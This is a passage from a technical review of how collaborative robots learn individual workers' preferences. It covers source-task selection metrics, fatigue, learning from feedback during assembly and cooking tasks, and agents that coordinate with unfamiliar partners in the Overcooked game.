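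But in simulations with one neglected feature, the results got worse again after too many such questions. People who attend only to the distance from the laptop don't show how they would weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. One participant also complained of not knowing how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. An assembly robot that asked only about keeping the same part would face the same problem, since it also needs to learn how much extra effort the worker would accept to keep that part.

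Neither method would work directly in the airplane studies, because a single demonstration of the source task gives the program no variation to measure. Asking for several demonstrations would remove much of the advantage of a short task.

### Choosing a better source task

The benefit of transfer may have been small because of the source task, which the researchers had designed by intuition and trial and error. In 2024 Nemlekar and colleagues developed two metrics for choosing a source task automatically. Both use behavioural equivalence classes, the sets of weights that produce the same demonstrations in a task.

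The first metric, information gain, measures how finely a source task S divides people by their weights:

H(S) = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the proportion of all possible weights that fall into class i. If everyone has to follow the same order, there is only one class, so the information gain is zero.

The other metric, behavioural equivalence classes similarity (BECS), also takes the target task T into account. For each set of weights w, it asks what share of the weights in the same source class are also in the same target class, then averages the answers:

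BECS(S, T) = average over w of |class of w in S ∩ class of w in T| / |class of w in S|

A BECS of 1 means that any weights that fit a person's source demonstration will also reproduce the person's behaviour in the target task.

The earlier wing-and-tail jobs can show the difference. Four hypothetical workers all give late effort a weight of 1, but they give keeping the same part a weight p of 0.25, 1, 4 or 10. On the big model, the first two workers separate the wing steps and the other two keep them together. On the small model, only the worker with p = 0.25 acts differently from the rest. The table compares the small model with two hypothetical source tasks, A and B.

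| Source task | Workers who act alike | Information gain (bits) | BECS with the big model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.25 / 1, 4 and 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Task A | 0.25 / 1 and 4 / 10 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Task B | 0.25 and 1 / 4 and 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Task A has the highest information gain, but it doesn't distinguish the worker with p = 1 from the one with p = 4, and they build the big model differently. Demonstrations of task B give less information about the workers but are enough to predict correctly how all four build the big model. Task B doesn't distinguish the workers with p = 0.25 and p = 1, so it would no longer be enough if the factory moved on to a product that those two build differently. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore recommend BECS when the target task is fixed and information gain when it keeps changing.

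In simulations, BECS predicted the accuracy of a source task almost perfectly (r = 0.98), and a two-step source task with a high BECS sometimes beat a more informative four-step one. But unlike real people, the simulated users always followed their weights exactly.

### Testing the choice with people

The researchers tested information gain in an online game in which 22 people assembled a satellite in 14 steps. The features were whether players kept or changed parts and tools. Each player did the most informative of 256 six-step source tasks, the least informative one and the satellite. Predictions for the satellite were 42% accurate when based on the most informative task and 36% when based on the least informative (p = 0.048).

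The least informative task forced everyone into the same order, so the program could not learn anything about a player from it. The difference of six percentage points is therefore an estimate of how much a well-chosen source task helps compared with knowing nothing about the player, and it amounts to less than one step in 14. Nemlekar and colleagues report that many players gave poor demonstrations and often changed their preferences between tasks. This may be partly because the players were strangers doing small paid jobs online, but workers new to a product might also take a while to settle on an order.

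The BECS experiment used the real airplane and a fairer comparison. Nineteen students did two source tasks, each with six steps that could be done in any order. The task with a BECS of 0.47 gave an accuracy of 0.81, and the task with a BECS of 0.15 gave 0.75 (p = 0.020), a difference of about one step per airplane.

In the lower-scoring task, any two steps that needed the same tool also needed the same part. When a student did such steps one after another, the program could not determine whether the student wanted to keep the same tool or the same part. The higher-scoring task had two pairs of steps that shared a tool but not a part. A designer could easily overlook the flaw in the lower-scoring task, because that task included all four kinds of step, from inserting short wires to screwing in long bolts, whereas the higher-scoring task left one kind out. This is a good reason to calculate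 a task's score before asking anyone for a demonstration.

Even the higher-scoring task had a BECS below one half, so the learned weights had less than a 50% chance of belonging to the right class. The predictions could still be mostly right because people in different classes often agree on most steps. The study did not compare either task with random weights, so it shows that some source tasks are better than others, but not how much the better one improves on having no source task.

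Both metrics also treat all weights as equally common. If nearly every worker in a factory likes to stay on the same part, a task that distinguishes among workers who don't will score well but help few people. Recordings of earlier workers could correct this, but the method would then depend on other people's data.

The researchers used the metrics only to choose the source task. They still picked the features by hand after pilot studies, and they changed them each time. The 2024 airplane study replaced the four effort features with two, for increasing and decreasing effort, and added features for changing parts and tools. The researchers also had to build the chosen source tasks themselves from generated descriptions.

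### Naming a preference instead of inferring it

A robot can also carry preferences to a new task without inferring them, if people say what they want. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. They trained it on demonstrations with labels such as "grasp low", then moved it to tasks whose demonstrations had no such labels.

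Before any training on the new tasks, the model followed the named preference in 80% and 88% of trials on two simulated tasks, but it often failed at the task itself. After ordinary training on the new demonstrations, it followed the preference in only 52% and 50% of trials, no better than choosing at random between two options. Learning the new task had overwritten what the model had learned about preferences. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model label the new demonstrations before training on them. The model then followed the preference in 83% and 90% of trials. With a real robot arm, the method raised the rate of following the preference from 52.5% to 92.5% across two changes of task, one of them from air hockey to billiards.

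These gains are much larger than those in the airplane studies, but the problem is different. Each new task needed about a hundred demonstrations, and the user had to choose from a fixed list of commands. The meaning of "grasp low", which carried over to the new tasks, is the same for everyone, whereas the airplane robot had to infer one person's preferences from six steps.

### Fatigue and changing circumstances

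All these studies assume that a person's weights stay roughly the same from the source task to the end of the target task. They also take the effort of each step from ratings that the person gave beforehand. The airplane takes about 10 minutes to build, so the experiments could hardly show whether a person's weights or ratings would change over a working day.

Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, had 16 people build wooden wall panels for one hour alone and one hour with a robot arm, with half an hour of rest after each. They also did mental arithmetic, looked for faults on a screen, and rated their mental and physical effort every six minutes. Their ratings rose during work and fell during rest, quickly at first and then more slowly. The same kind of work therefore feels harder at the end of an hour than at the beginning,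 which a single rating taken before work cannot reflect.

Fatigue could change the order in which a worker does the steps even if the weights stayed the same. On the big model, the worker with p = 4 scores 13.5 by keeping the wing steps together and 11.5 by separating them. Suppose every step feels three times as hard after several hours. Keeping the wing steps together now scores 4 + 28.5 = 32.5, and separating them scores 34.5, so the worker separates them. A robot that updates only its estimate of the weights would conclude that the worker no longer cares much about staying on one part. Its predictions might be right for the rest of the shift but wrong the next morning, when the worker is rested.

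A better model would let the effort values change but keep the weights fixed. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues make a similar separation to handle circumstances such as a hot stove. People using their program compare two situations and choose the one in which the robot better respects a single feature, such as its distance from a person when it is carrying a sharp utensil. The program learns from these choices how the circumstances change the importance of that feature. The 12 people in their user study made 100 comparisons per feature, and their satisfaction with the result levelled off after about 50.

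Their answers also showed that circumstances affect people differently. For the distance from a person, six of the 12 shared one general pattern, and the other six described five variations on it. If workers vary as much in how fatigue affects them, a robot would have to learn a separate fatigue curve for each worker, and 50 questions per feature is far more to ask of a worker than the single short demonstration that made transfer attractive.

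Felt effort may also not drive people's choices as directly as the reward function assumes. In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026), people lifted loads with and without assistance. Their sense of fatigue grew faster with assistance, even after the researchers accounted for the loads, and it was not simply related to which loads they chose. A robot that takes over the heavy lifting may therefore change a worker's preferred order by more or less than the reduction in effort would suggest, and ratings from solo practice may poorly predict what the worker will want with a robot present.

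*A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes schedulers that use a fatigue model of each worker to divide up jobs or allocate rest, balancing the time the job takes against how tired people get. These schedulers decide who should do a step, whereas a robot that fetches parts has to predict when a person will want to do it. Their fatigue models might supply the changing effort values that the airplane studies lack.

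In theory, a program could also learn weights that change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* covers rewards that vary during a task and reduces the ambiguity by favouring explanations with the fewest changes. This approach suits a worker who changes strategy once, for example after a break, better than one who tires gradually. Allowing weights to change also worsens the shortage of data, because each change adds another set of weights to learn from the same few steps.

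## Experiments in which the robot learns while the work goes on

A robot trained on recordings of people working alone may still bring the wrong part, because the recordings don't show how people react to its deliveries. They also don't show what people want from the robot, such as which steps it should take over or how many parts should be on the bench at once.

Learning during the job can help with both problems, and the 2023 robot-arm study did some of this by updating transferred weights. But the robot then learns from actions it has partly caused, so it may mistake a worker's reaction to its behavior for a preference, as could happen in the box-finishing task.

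### Swapping roles

In cross-training, the method that preceded the box-finishing study, a person and a robot swap roles, as people in human teams already do when they train. While the person plays the robot's part, their actions show how they would like the robot to behave. In *Human-robot cross-training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tested this with 36 people against standard reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards for its actions. Cross-training significantly improved team performance, the robot's perceived performance and people's trust in it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Human/Robot Cross-Training Touted in MIT Study* (2013) quotes Nikolaidis as calling the results the first evidence that human-robot teams benefit from switching roles.

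Both partners learn during cross-training, so the improvement may come partly from people getting to know the robot. In *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) suggest using the convergence of the robot's model to detect human errors as they happen. But the model could also fail to converge because the person is still adjusting to the robot.

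### People who adapt to the robot

Later work by the same group also modelled how the person adjusts to the robot. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a person and a robot carrying a table, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. If they disagree, the person may switch to the robot's direction, and their inclination to do so is their adaptability, α. To keep the model simple, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) assumes that people base their decisions on only their last few interactions with the robot.

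The robot treats its partner's adaptability, α, as a hidden type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people switch to the robot's direction 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The robot turns clockwise and its partner pulls the other way. If the partner then switches, the robot's belief that they are adaptable rises from 50% to 80%, and it can keep turning clockwise. If the partner instead refuses twice, the belief falls to 6%, and the robot should probably give way. A robot that did not model α would take the switch as evidence that its partner had preferred clockwise all along.

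Nikolaidis and colleagues report that teams performed better with mutual adaptation than when only the robot adapted, because many people adopted the robot's strategy. Trust ratings were comparable. However, the robot leads adaptable people away from their first choice towards one its reward function scores higher, which is a different aim from acting as they prefer. That seems reasonable if one way of turning the table is clearly more efficient. It is harder to justify for the order of steps in assembling a bookcase, where the builder may have reasons that the reward function leaves out.

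*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes how people and agents adapt to each other in fields including manufacturing, brain-computer interfaces and teleoperation. When a robot learns from its partner's actions, some of those actions are therefore likely to be adjustments to the robot's own behaviour.

### Preferences about how the team works

In *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017) had a robot learn how its partner wanted the whole team to work. An ordinary Markov decision process allows only one action at a time, but in a team the person may screw two pieces together while the robot fetches a third. Munzer and colleagues therefore separated the decision to start an activity, which takes no time, from the activity itself. The state includes every activity in progress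 and the time each has left.

For example, suppose the person starts to position a handle, which takes 5 seconds, and the robot starts to pick up a side piece, which takes 3. If neither starts anything else, the model moves the clock forward by 3 seconds. The robot is then holding the piece and can make another decision, while the person needs 2 more seconds to position the handle.

The robot knows the task in advance, so it can calculate the long-run value Q_task of each decision d in each state s. From its partner it learns a correction, Q_p:

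Q_full(s, d) = Q_task(s, d) + Q_p(s, d)

If fetching the next piece now or later is equally good for the task, both decisions might have a value of 10. For a person who likes a clear workspace, a correction of −1 lowers the value of fetching early to 9, so the robot waits. The formula also assigns values to the person's decisions, and the robot lets the person take the initiative whenever the person's best option has a higher value than any of its own.

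Munzer and colleagues define preferences as choices among equally good ways to do the task. This definition leaves out people who would accept slower work in return for a clear workspace.

The robot learns from corrections to its decisions. In a follow-up, *Efficient behavior learning in human–robot collaboration*, Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017) also had it learn by watching. If the robot predicts that the person will act, or that both of them will wait, it records whatever the person does as the right decision for that state. When it is fairly sure that it should act, it acts without asking, and if the person doesn't object before it finishes, it records the decision as correct. When it is less sure, it asks first. It measures its confidence by training 50 models on random parts of the data and comparing how much their predictions differ.

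This robot needed 56 explicit instructions over 20 simulated assemblies of a toolbox. A robot that learned only from the first 10 assemblies needed 115, but made 0.3 fewer errors.

In both papers, a user also assembled the toolbox with a real Baxter robot. In the first, the user gave feedback 19 times during the first assembly and 5 times during the fourth, even though one piece started in a different place. In the second, the number of times the user had to change the robot's suggestion fell from 22 to 6 to 4 over three assemblies. The robot learned quickly from corrections in both tests, but the user in the first was following a set plan. The tests can't show how well the robot would learn from workers who are still deciding how they want to work with it.

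Such workers might also not object to everything they dislike. In simulation, the robot still learned the preferences when 40% of its mistakes went uncorrected, although it eventually needed more feedback. But the simulated user missed corrections at random, so it would object to each kind of mistake sooner or later. If a real worker always puts up with the same early delivery, the robot will keep recording approval, even though the worker is only reacting to what the robot did.

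### Who does which part

People can also care about which part of the job is theirs. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) give the example of someone who wants to unload the glasses from a dishwasher because they don't trust the robot with them. The robot has limits of its own, and can unload plates most safely. The team's reward is the sum of three parts:

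R = R_task + R_robot + R_person

The last part, R_person, scores the person's own actions, and only the person knows it. The robot starts with a list of possible versions of R_person and updates its belief in each as it watches the person work.

To interpret a person's action, the robot assumes that the person expects it to respond as well as possible. It then checks whether the action would have been best under each version of R_person. With the paper's settings, the robot treats an action that is best under one version but not another as about 2.2 times as likely under the first. If it initially gave each version a 50% probability, one such action would raise the probability of the first to 69%. An action that is best under both versions leaves the probabilities unchanged.

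The robot's move can leave the person with no choice. Suppose three bowls and a cup remain. If the robot takes the cup, the person has to take a bowl whatever they prefer, so the robot learns nothing. If the robot takes a bowl, the person can choose between the cup and a bowl. One version of the program therefore adds a bonus for moves that leave the person an informative choice. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the bonus raises the team's total from 22 points to 25, because the robot learns that the person wants the cup.

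The assumption about what the person expects can also mislead the robot. In the main task, partners clear objects from a shared workspace and must move the heavy ones together. Someone who would rather clear a heavy object, but no longer expects the robot to help, will pick up a light one. The robot will then infer a preference for light objects, although the person is reacting to its past behaviour.

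Five people tried four versions of the robot in a pilot study on a computer. By the third round, teams earned 86% of the best possible reward with the bonus and 72% without it. They earned 62% with a program that learned a single reward for the whole team, and 48% with one designed on the assumption that the person would act as a teacher. Zhao and colleagues did no statistical tests because the sample was small. In simulations of the main task, the bonus made no significant difference. The participants were probably assigned preferences, because calculating the best possible reward requires knowing what each person is supposed to prefer.

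The formula also has no term for what the person wants the robot to do, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, R_person cannot represent the preference of someone who doesn't mind what they unload themselves but doesn't want the robot to touch the glasses.

### The person's own actions as feedback

In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply one set of preferences to both partners. A robot passes ingredients to a person, who makes a pizza. Both know which ingredients belong on it, but only the person knows how they want the team to go about it. The rewards for the person's action a_H and the robot's action a_R are

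R_H(s, a_H) = G_H(s, a_H) + γ w·φ_H(s, a_H)

R_R(s, a_R) = G_R(s, a_R) + γ w·φ_R(s, a_R)

G rewards progress in making the pizza, and γ sets how much the preferences matter. The features φ describe the action in relation to the preferences. Because both formulas use the same weights w, a robot that sees someone put on the cheese before the sauce can infer that it should bring the cheese first. Six of the eight weights concern the order of the ingredients, and the other two concern how many ingredients the person wants on the shared workspace at once.

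The robot receives two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback comes from two buttons, which the person can press to approve or disapprove of the robot's last action. Implicit feedback comes from the person's own work. Whenever the person acts, the program marks that action as accepted and everything else the person could have done as rejected. It then looks for the weights that make all the accepted actions most probable, where the probability of a single choice is

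P(a | w) = exp(β R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β R(s, a′))

The sum covers all available actions a′, and β describes how consistently the person picks the better option. For a button press, the program uses the robot's reward and options instead.

The list of available actions helps the program distinguish preferences from forced moves. In an invented example, the robot assigns equal probability to the person preferring to add cheese first (a weight of 1) or sauce first (a weight of −1). Adding any ingredient earns 2 points towards the pizza, returning one earns nothing, and β and γ are both 1. The person adds the cheese.

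| What the person could have done | Probability of adding cheese if they like cheese first | Probability of adding cheese if they like sauce first | New belief in cheese first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add cheese or add sauce | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Add cheese or return it | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| Only add cheese | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The same action is good evidence of a preference when both ingredients are within reach, but no evidence when the person has no alternative. The middle row is harder to interpret, since someone who likes sauce first may add the cheese because returning it would be a nuisance or might seem rude to the robot. The formula accounts for this only to the extent that the designer has assigned a suitable value to returning an ingredient.

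Using the same weights for both partners also assumes that people want the robot to work the way they do. This makes sense for the order of ingredients, but less so for dividing up the work. One of Munzer and colleagues' simulated users disliked picking up blue blocks and wanted the robot to do it. If each partner's features recorded only whether that partner picked up a blue block, the robot would learn to avoid blue blocks too. A designer could reverse the feature for the robot, but would have to know about such preferences in advance. Candon and colleagues restrict their method to teams with fixed roles and to preferences that favor the same behavior from both partners.

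### What the pizza experiment found

Candon and colleagues first simulated 100 people who each made 10 pizzas. The distance between the learned and true weights averaged 0.25 with explicit feedback alone, 0.24 with implicit feedback alone and 0.15 with both, a significant improvement over either kind alone. However, the simulated people judged every robot action and never pressed the wrong button. The error grew when the program used the wrong value for how consistently people acted on their preferences.

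Then 21 people, mostly students, made three pizzas each with a real robot arm. A second, table-top robot talked to them and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. Each participant first chose a preference from a set and went through hypothetical situations to make sure they understood it. The table shows the results after three pizzas. Conflict is the share of actions in which the robot, if it followed the learned weights, would not choose the best action.

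| Feedback used | Distance from true weights | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Implicit only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

With both kinds of feedback, the distance was about 16% smaller than with explicit feedback alone. The three conditions did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.07). Explicit feedback alone did significantly worse than the average of all three (p = 0.037), but the researchers did not compare the conditions in pairs, and they advise caution.

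The conflict figures matter more to someone waiting for an ingredient. On this measure, learning from the person's actions alone did slightly better than learning from actions and button presses together, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a robot can learn at least as well from people's work as from their ratings, but little reason to think that the ratings add much. Even in the best condition, the robot would have acted against the person's preferences about a third of the time.

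During the sessions, the robot chose its actions according to the recipe alone, and the researchers ran the learning program on the recordings afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have responded to a robot that gradually changed its behaviour.

Asking participants to choose a preference from a set gave the researchers true weights to compare with the learned ones. It also made participants more likely to act on a preference, since they had just rehearsed a rule and knew they were supposed to follow it. In an ordinary kitchen, a cook who only mildly prefers cheese first would probably use whatever the robot brought. The program can represent this as a low β, meaning that the cook's choices are partly random, but a single number for randomness cannot describe how those choices depend on what the robot brings.

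Candon and colleagues calibrated β for each participant on a practice pizza, which the participant made following a basic preference. A robot in a workplace would need a similar practice round, or a way to estimate β during the work. The program also needs the relevant features specified in advance, and it models people as looking only one action ahead. If a cook returns the olives to make room for the cheese, the program will evaluate the return by its immediate reward alone.

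It is also unclear how to interpret it when people don't press a button. Munzer and colleagues' robot counts this as approval, while Candon and colleagues' program records it as no explicit feedback. In her dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) lists the question of when people choose to give feedback as open. She also studies other signals and finds that facial expressions can help predict people's preferences.

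### Several rounds with the same person

Some differences between people become visible too late for the robot to adapt in the same round. In the painting task in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, the robot must choose its first tray of paint before it sees which hand its partner will use to secure the workpiece, so it can avoid the partner's arm only if it remembers earlier rounds. It also learns how long the person takes to do each step, and uses this to decide who should brush on the paint.

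The robot starts with a map of where a new partner is likely to be, averaged over previous partners, and updates it after each round. Suppose half the previous partners were left-handed, so the robot's starting estimate of the crowding cost on the left side is 0.5. The new partner is left-handed, and the cost measured on that side is 0.9 in every round. If the robot gives its starting estimate the same weight as one round, the estimate rises to 0.7 after one round, 0.77 after two and 0.8 after three.

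This is the clearest case in these experiments of a robot using data from earlier partners to help a new one. But a robot that sorted the earlier partners into left-handed and right-handed types, instead of averaging them, could have recognised the new partner's type after a single round.

Thirty-two people worked with four versions of the robot for seven rounds each. One version adapted to people's movements, one to their speed, one to both and one to neither. Adapting to movement significantly reduced crowding (p < 0.001), and adapting to speed significantly reduced the time lost (p < 0.005). People also ranked the versions that adapted to movement higher and found that these versions got in their way less. Because one version didn't adapt, the study could measure the benefit of adapting to the individual, which the box-finishing experiment could not measure.

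However, the researchers created the differences between individuals. They told half the participants to use their left hand and half their right, trained half to brush quickly and half slowly, and had everyone practise until they were consistent. The movements therefore didn't reflect participants' preferences or reactions to the robot. This training made the robot's learning easier, because the method assumes that people behave consistently from round to round. The researchers warn that fatigue and the robot's behaviour could change how people work.

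Some participants seemed more comfortable than others with the robot close to them, a difference that nobody had assigned. This looks like a real preference about the robot's share of the work, but the robot could not learn it because it used the same balance between speed and distance for everyone. The robot also assigned the brushing based on the time and crowding it expected, without considering who would rather do it.

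### Learning from reactions

A person's reaction to the robot can be useful evidence if the program treats it as a reaction. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They assume that a person who steps in prefers the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned, but not that the correction is the best possible movement. They also test the idea that people see the robot's behaviour as getting worse until they intervene.

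Using both kinds of comparison, the program could infer the goal of the task and estimate how soon a person would step in. It did not do significantly worse on people left out of the training data than on new corrections from people who might be in it. The program learned one model for everyone, so a general pattern in how people judge a robot's movements carried over to new people. A robot could use this pattern from a new worker's first day, but it would still have to learn what that worker likes.

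In the experiments by Munzer and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Candon and colleagues, the robot started learning afresh for each person, so they did not test whether one person's data could help it learn another's preferences. Munzer and colleagues did, however, reuse a simulated user's preferences after adding a block to the task. Candon and colleagues began with random weights for each participant, but could have used the average weights of the other 20 or a few common types. With only three pizzas per person, a better starting point might have helped more than a second kind of feedback.

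## Simulated partners and game studies

A robot can learn only so much about a person from a few demonstrations, so earlier experience with many kinds of partner helps. No laboratory could recruit enough people to provide this experience, so many researchers simulate the partners instead. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,096 simulated kitchens at once and trained each agent, a program that chooses actions, for 3 billion steps in about a day. A person making three or four moves a second would need more than 20 years of non-stop play to take that many steps.

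Most of the partners in this section are agents that learned to play by trial and error, whereas the simulated users in the transfer studies followed weights the researchers gave them.

### Cooking with a stranger

Most of this research uses a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. They share the points for each soup. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works with a partner it has not trained with.

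Testing an agent with an unfamiliar partner resembles the tests on held-out people, but the partner is often another program, such as a separately trained agent or a program that imitates recorded players. Only tests with real people show directly whether an agent can help someone new.

Agents trained only with copies of themselves often fail with unfamiliar partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some learn to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise, so they get in each other's way. In the *OvercookedV2* experiments (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), agents in such a kitchen averaged 214 points with their own copies and 96 with separately trained agents.

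### Learning strategies from artificial cooks

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, applied the idea of worker types to a harder version of the game, with two recipes, three cooking stations and deadlines. They derived the types entirely from trained agents, rather than from human demonstrations as in the box-finishing study, which was led by Nikolaidis, a co-author of this paper.

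The researchers started with several populations of artificial cooks. In one, 24 cooks had different likes and dislikes. A cook that liked washing plates earned 20 extra points each time, and one that disliked it lost 30. This reverses inverse reinforcement learning, because the researchers chose the rewards and the cooks learned behaviour to fit them. The training data were recordings of 500 to 700 games from each population.

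A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learned to represent the cooks' behaviour. Its encoder turns 50 steps of a cook's observations and actions into a code z of eight numbers. Its decoder uses the code and the cook's current view o to predict the next 50 actions. Training maximises

E[log p(next actions | z, o)] − β D(q(z | recent steps) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, D measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, q, departs from a standard bell curve, p, and β sets the term's weight. The second term keeps the codes close together, so a code between those of two recorded cooks should also produce plausible behaviour. The decoder can therefore simulate cooks who were not in the data.

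Li and colleagues grouped the codes into K strategies with k-means, a procedure similar to the one used for the box-finishing demonstrations. They chose the K that gave compact, well-separated groups. In one kitchen this was 11, which also gave the best score with artificial partners, 866 points compared with 651 for a single group and 741 for eight.

Next they trained the cooperating agent. Before each game, the program picks a strategy and draws a code from near that strategy's centre, and the decoder uses the code to control a cook. The program picks a strategy more often if the team scores badly with it. The agent is a single network that is given its partner's strategy. For each strategy, it learns a separate list of adjustments to its likelihood of taking each of 27 actions. The agent trained for 40 million steps, or about 17,000 games, each with a newly drawn partner.

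### Inferring the strategy during play

With a new partner, the agent has to work out the strategy for itself. It starts by giving all K strategies equal weight. For each strategy c, the decoder predicts what the partner will do next. After the partner acts, the agent updates the weights w in two steps:

v_c = w_c p_c^η / Σ w_k p_k^η

new w_c = (1 − α) v_c + α / K

Here p_c is the probability of the partner's actual action under strategy c. If η were 1 and α were 0, this would be Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues set η to 0.2, which makes each action count for less, and α to 0.4, which redistributes 40% of the total weight equally among the strategies after every action. The agent then plays the response it learned for the strategy with the most weight.

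This redistribution, called fixed share, helps when a partner changes strategy. In an invented example, a partner takes 20 actions that each have a probability of 80% under the first of two strategies and 20% under the second. The partner then switches to the second strategy, and the probabilities reverse.

| Actions since the switch | Weight of first strategy with sharing | Weight of first strategy without sharing |
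|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 52% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 99.3% |

With sharing, the agent changes its response after two actions, rather than the 21 it would take without sharing. But two atypical actions in a row can also make the agent change its response when the partner's strategy hasn't changed.

Fixed share is a method for minimising regret, the difference between the agent's total prediction error and that of the best sequence of strategies in hindsight, with a limited number of switches. If α is well chosen, the average regret per step shrinks as the game gets longer. But this guarantee only compares the agent with the strategies on its list, so it is little help with a partner who fits none of them.

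### Results with artificial partners and with people

Li and colleagues compared their agent with two others. One, GAMMA, also trains with partners from a generative model but does not sort them into strategies. The other is a single policy trained with the whole population. The table gives the agents' average scores with 12 held-out artificial cooks, after training on the population with likes and dislikes.

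| Kitchen | Inferred strategies | GAMMA | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The held-out cooks also had likes and dislikes, so they may have resembled the training partners. However, agents trained on two populations that had no likes or dislikes still scored 710 and 721 in the open kitchen, more than the agents they were compared with.

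In the forced-coordination kitchen, neither cook can complete a dish alone, so an agent with an unskilled partner earns few points to learn from. The program makes this worse by choosing such partners more often. A robot that can fetch parts but not join them would depend on its partner in much the same way.

The researchers then recruited 119 people online. Each played a four-minute game with each of the three agents in the same kitchen. Teams scored significantly higher with the agent that inferred strategies than with either of the other two (p = 0.003 for the overall difference). People also rated it higher than the single policy for fluency and trust. The researchers excluded inactive players and careless survey answers, which, judging by the reported statistics, left about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings.

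This is better evidence for using types than the box-finishing experiment provides, because that experiment had no condition with one policy for everyone. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can only generalise to partners who behave like those in the training data. The human results suggest that many of the players behaved enough like the artificial cooks for the agent to generalise to them, but we don't know how many players fitted none of the strategies.

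### Grouping partners by the help they need

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group partners by how well they work with one another's teammates. They train agents in pairs, then mix the pairs. If J(A, B) is the score of the first agent from pair A with the second from pair B, the similarity of the pairs is

s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

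For example, if each original pair scores 200 and the mixed pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400, or 0.7. Partners who act differently can belong to the same group if the same teammate suits both. This grouping makes sense for a robot, which only needs to distinguish workers who need different help. But measuring similarity this way requires many mixed games, which would be hard to arrange with real workers.

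Ni and colleagues train a separate policy for each group of partners. They also train theory-of-mind networks, which predict which of 44 intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion. They train one general network on all the partners and a separate network on each group. During play, the agent uses the policy for the group whose network's predictions best match those of the general network.

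Ni and colleagues tested the method with 10 held-out agents. It matched or beat a single policy in six of seven kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. The held-out partners, like the training partners, were trained agents, so these results don't show how well the groups fit people. Ni and colleagues mention an earlier method, MESH, that instead learned its strategies from recordings of people playing together.

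### Partners who go out of sight

In a warehouse, a worker may disappear behind a shelf. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. They used the same game as Li and colleagues, but let each cook see only the seven-by-seven square of cells around itself.

When an agent has a limited view, different partner strategies look alike because much of what the partner does happens out of sight. Yang and colleagues therefore train one encoder on everything either cook can see, then train a second to produce similar codes from one cook's view alone. The cooperating agent also keeps one belief about where its partner is and will be, and another about what the partner will do over the next few steps and in the longer run.

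With 12 held-out artificial partners in the open kitchen, the agent scored 249 points, compared with 166 for the best rival. The improved encoder alone raised the score from 163 to 182, so most of the gain came from adding the beliefs. In the forced-coordination kitchen, the agent's lead of 1.4 points was well within the margin of error.

Sixty-six people then played a two-minute game with each of three agents, without knowing which was which. They averaged 476.0 points with the new agent and 370.4 and 355.7 with the other two, and 48 of the 66 ranked the new agent first. The study did not include Li and colleagues' agent, so we can't rank it against the new one.

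These strategies also came from trained agents. Training the program's beliefs requires data on where the partner was and what it did while out of sight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this data is easy to get in a simulation but may be difficult or costly to collect in the real world.

### Adapting to a partner or coping with surprises

An agent can score higher with strangers without recognising their strategies. Gessler and colleagues trained agents only with copies of themselves, but started each game from a situation that had arisen when separately trained agents played together. This raised the average score with strangers from 59 to 140 in one kitchen, and from 96 to 198 in the ring. The agents had learned how to carry on from unfamiliar situations, but nothing about anyone else's strategy. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing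 zero-shot coordination.

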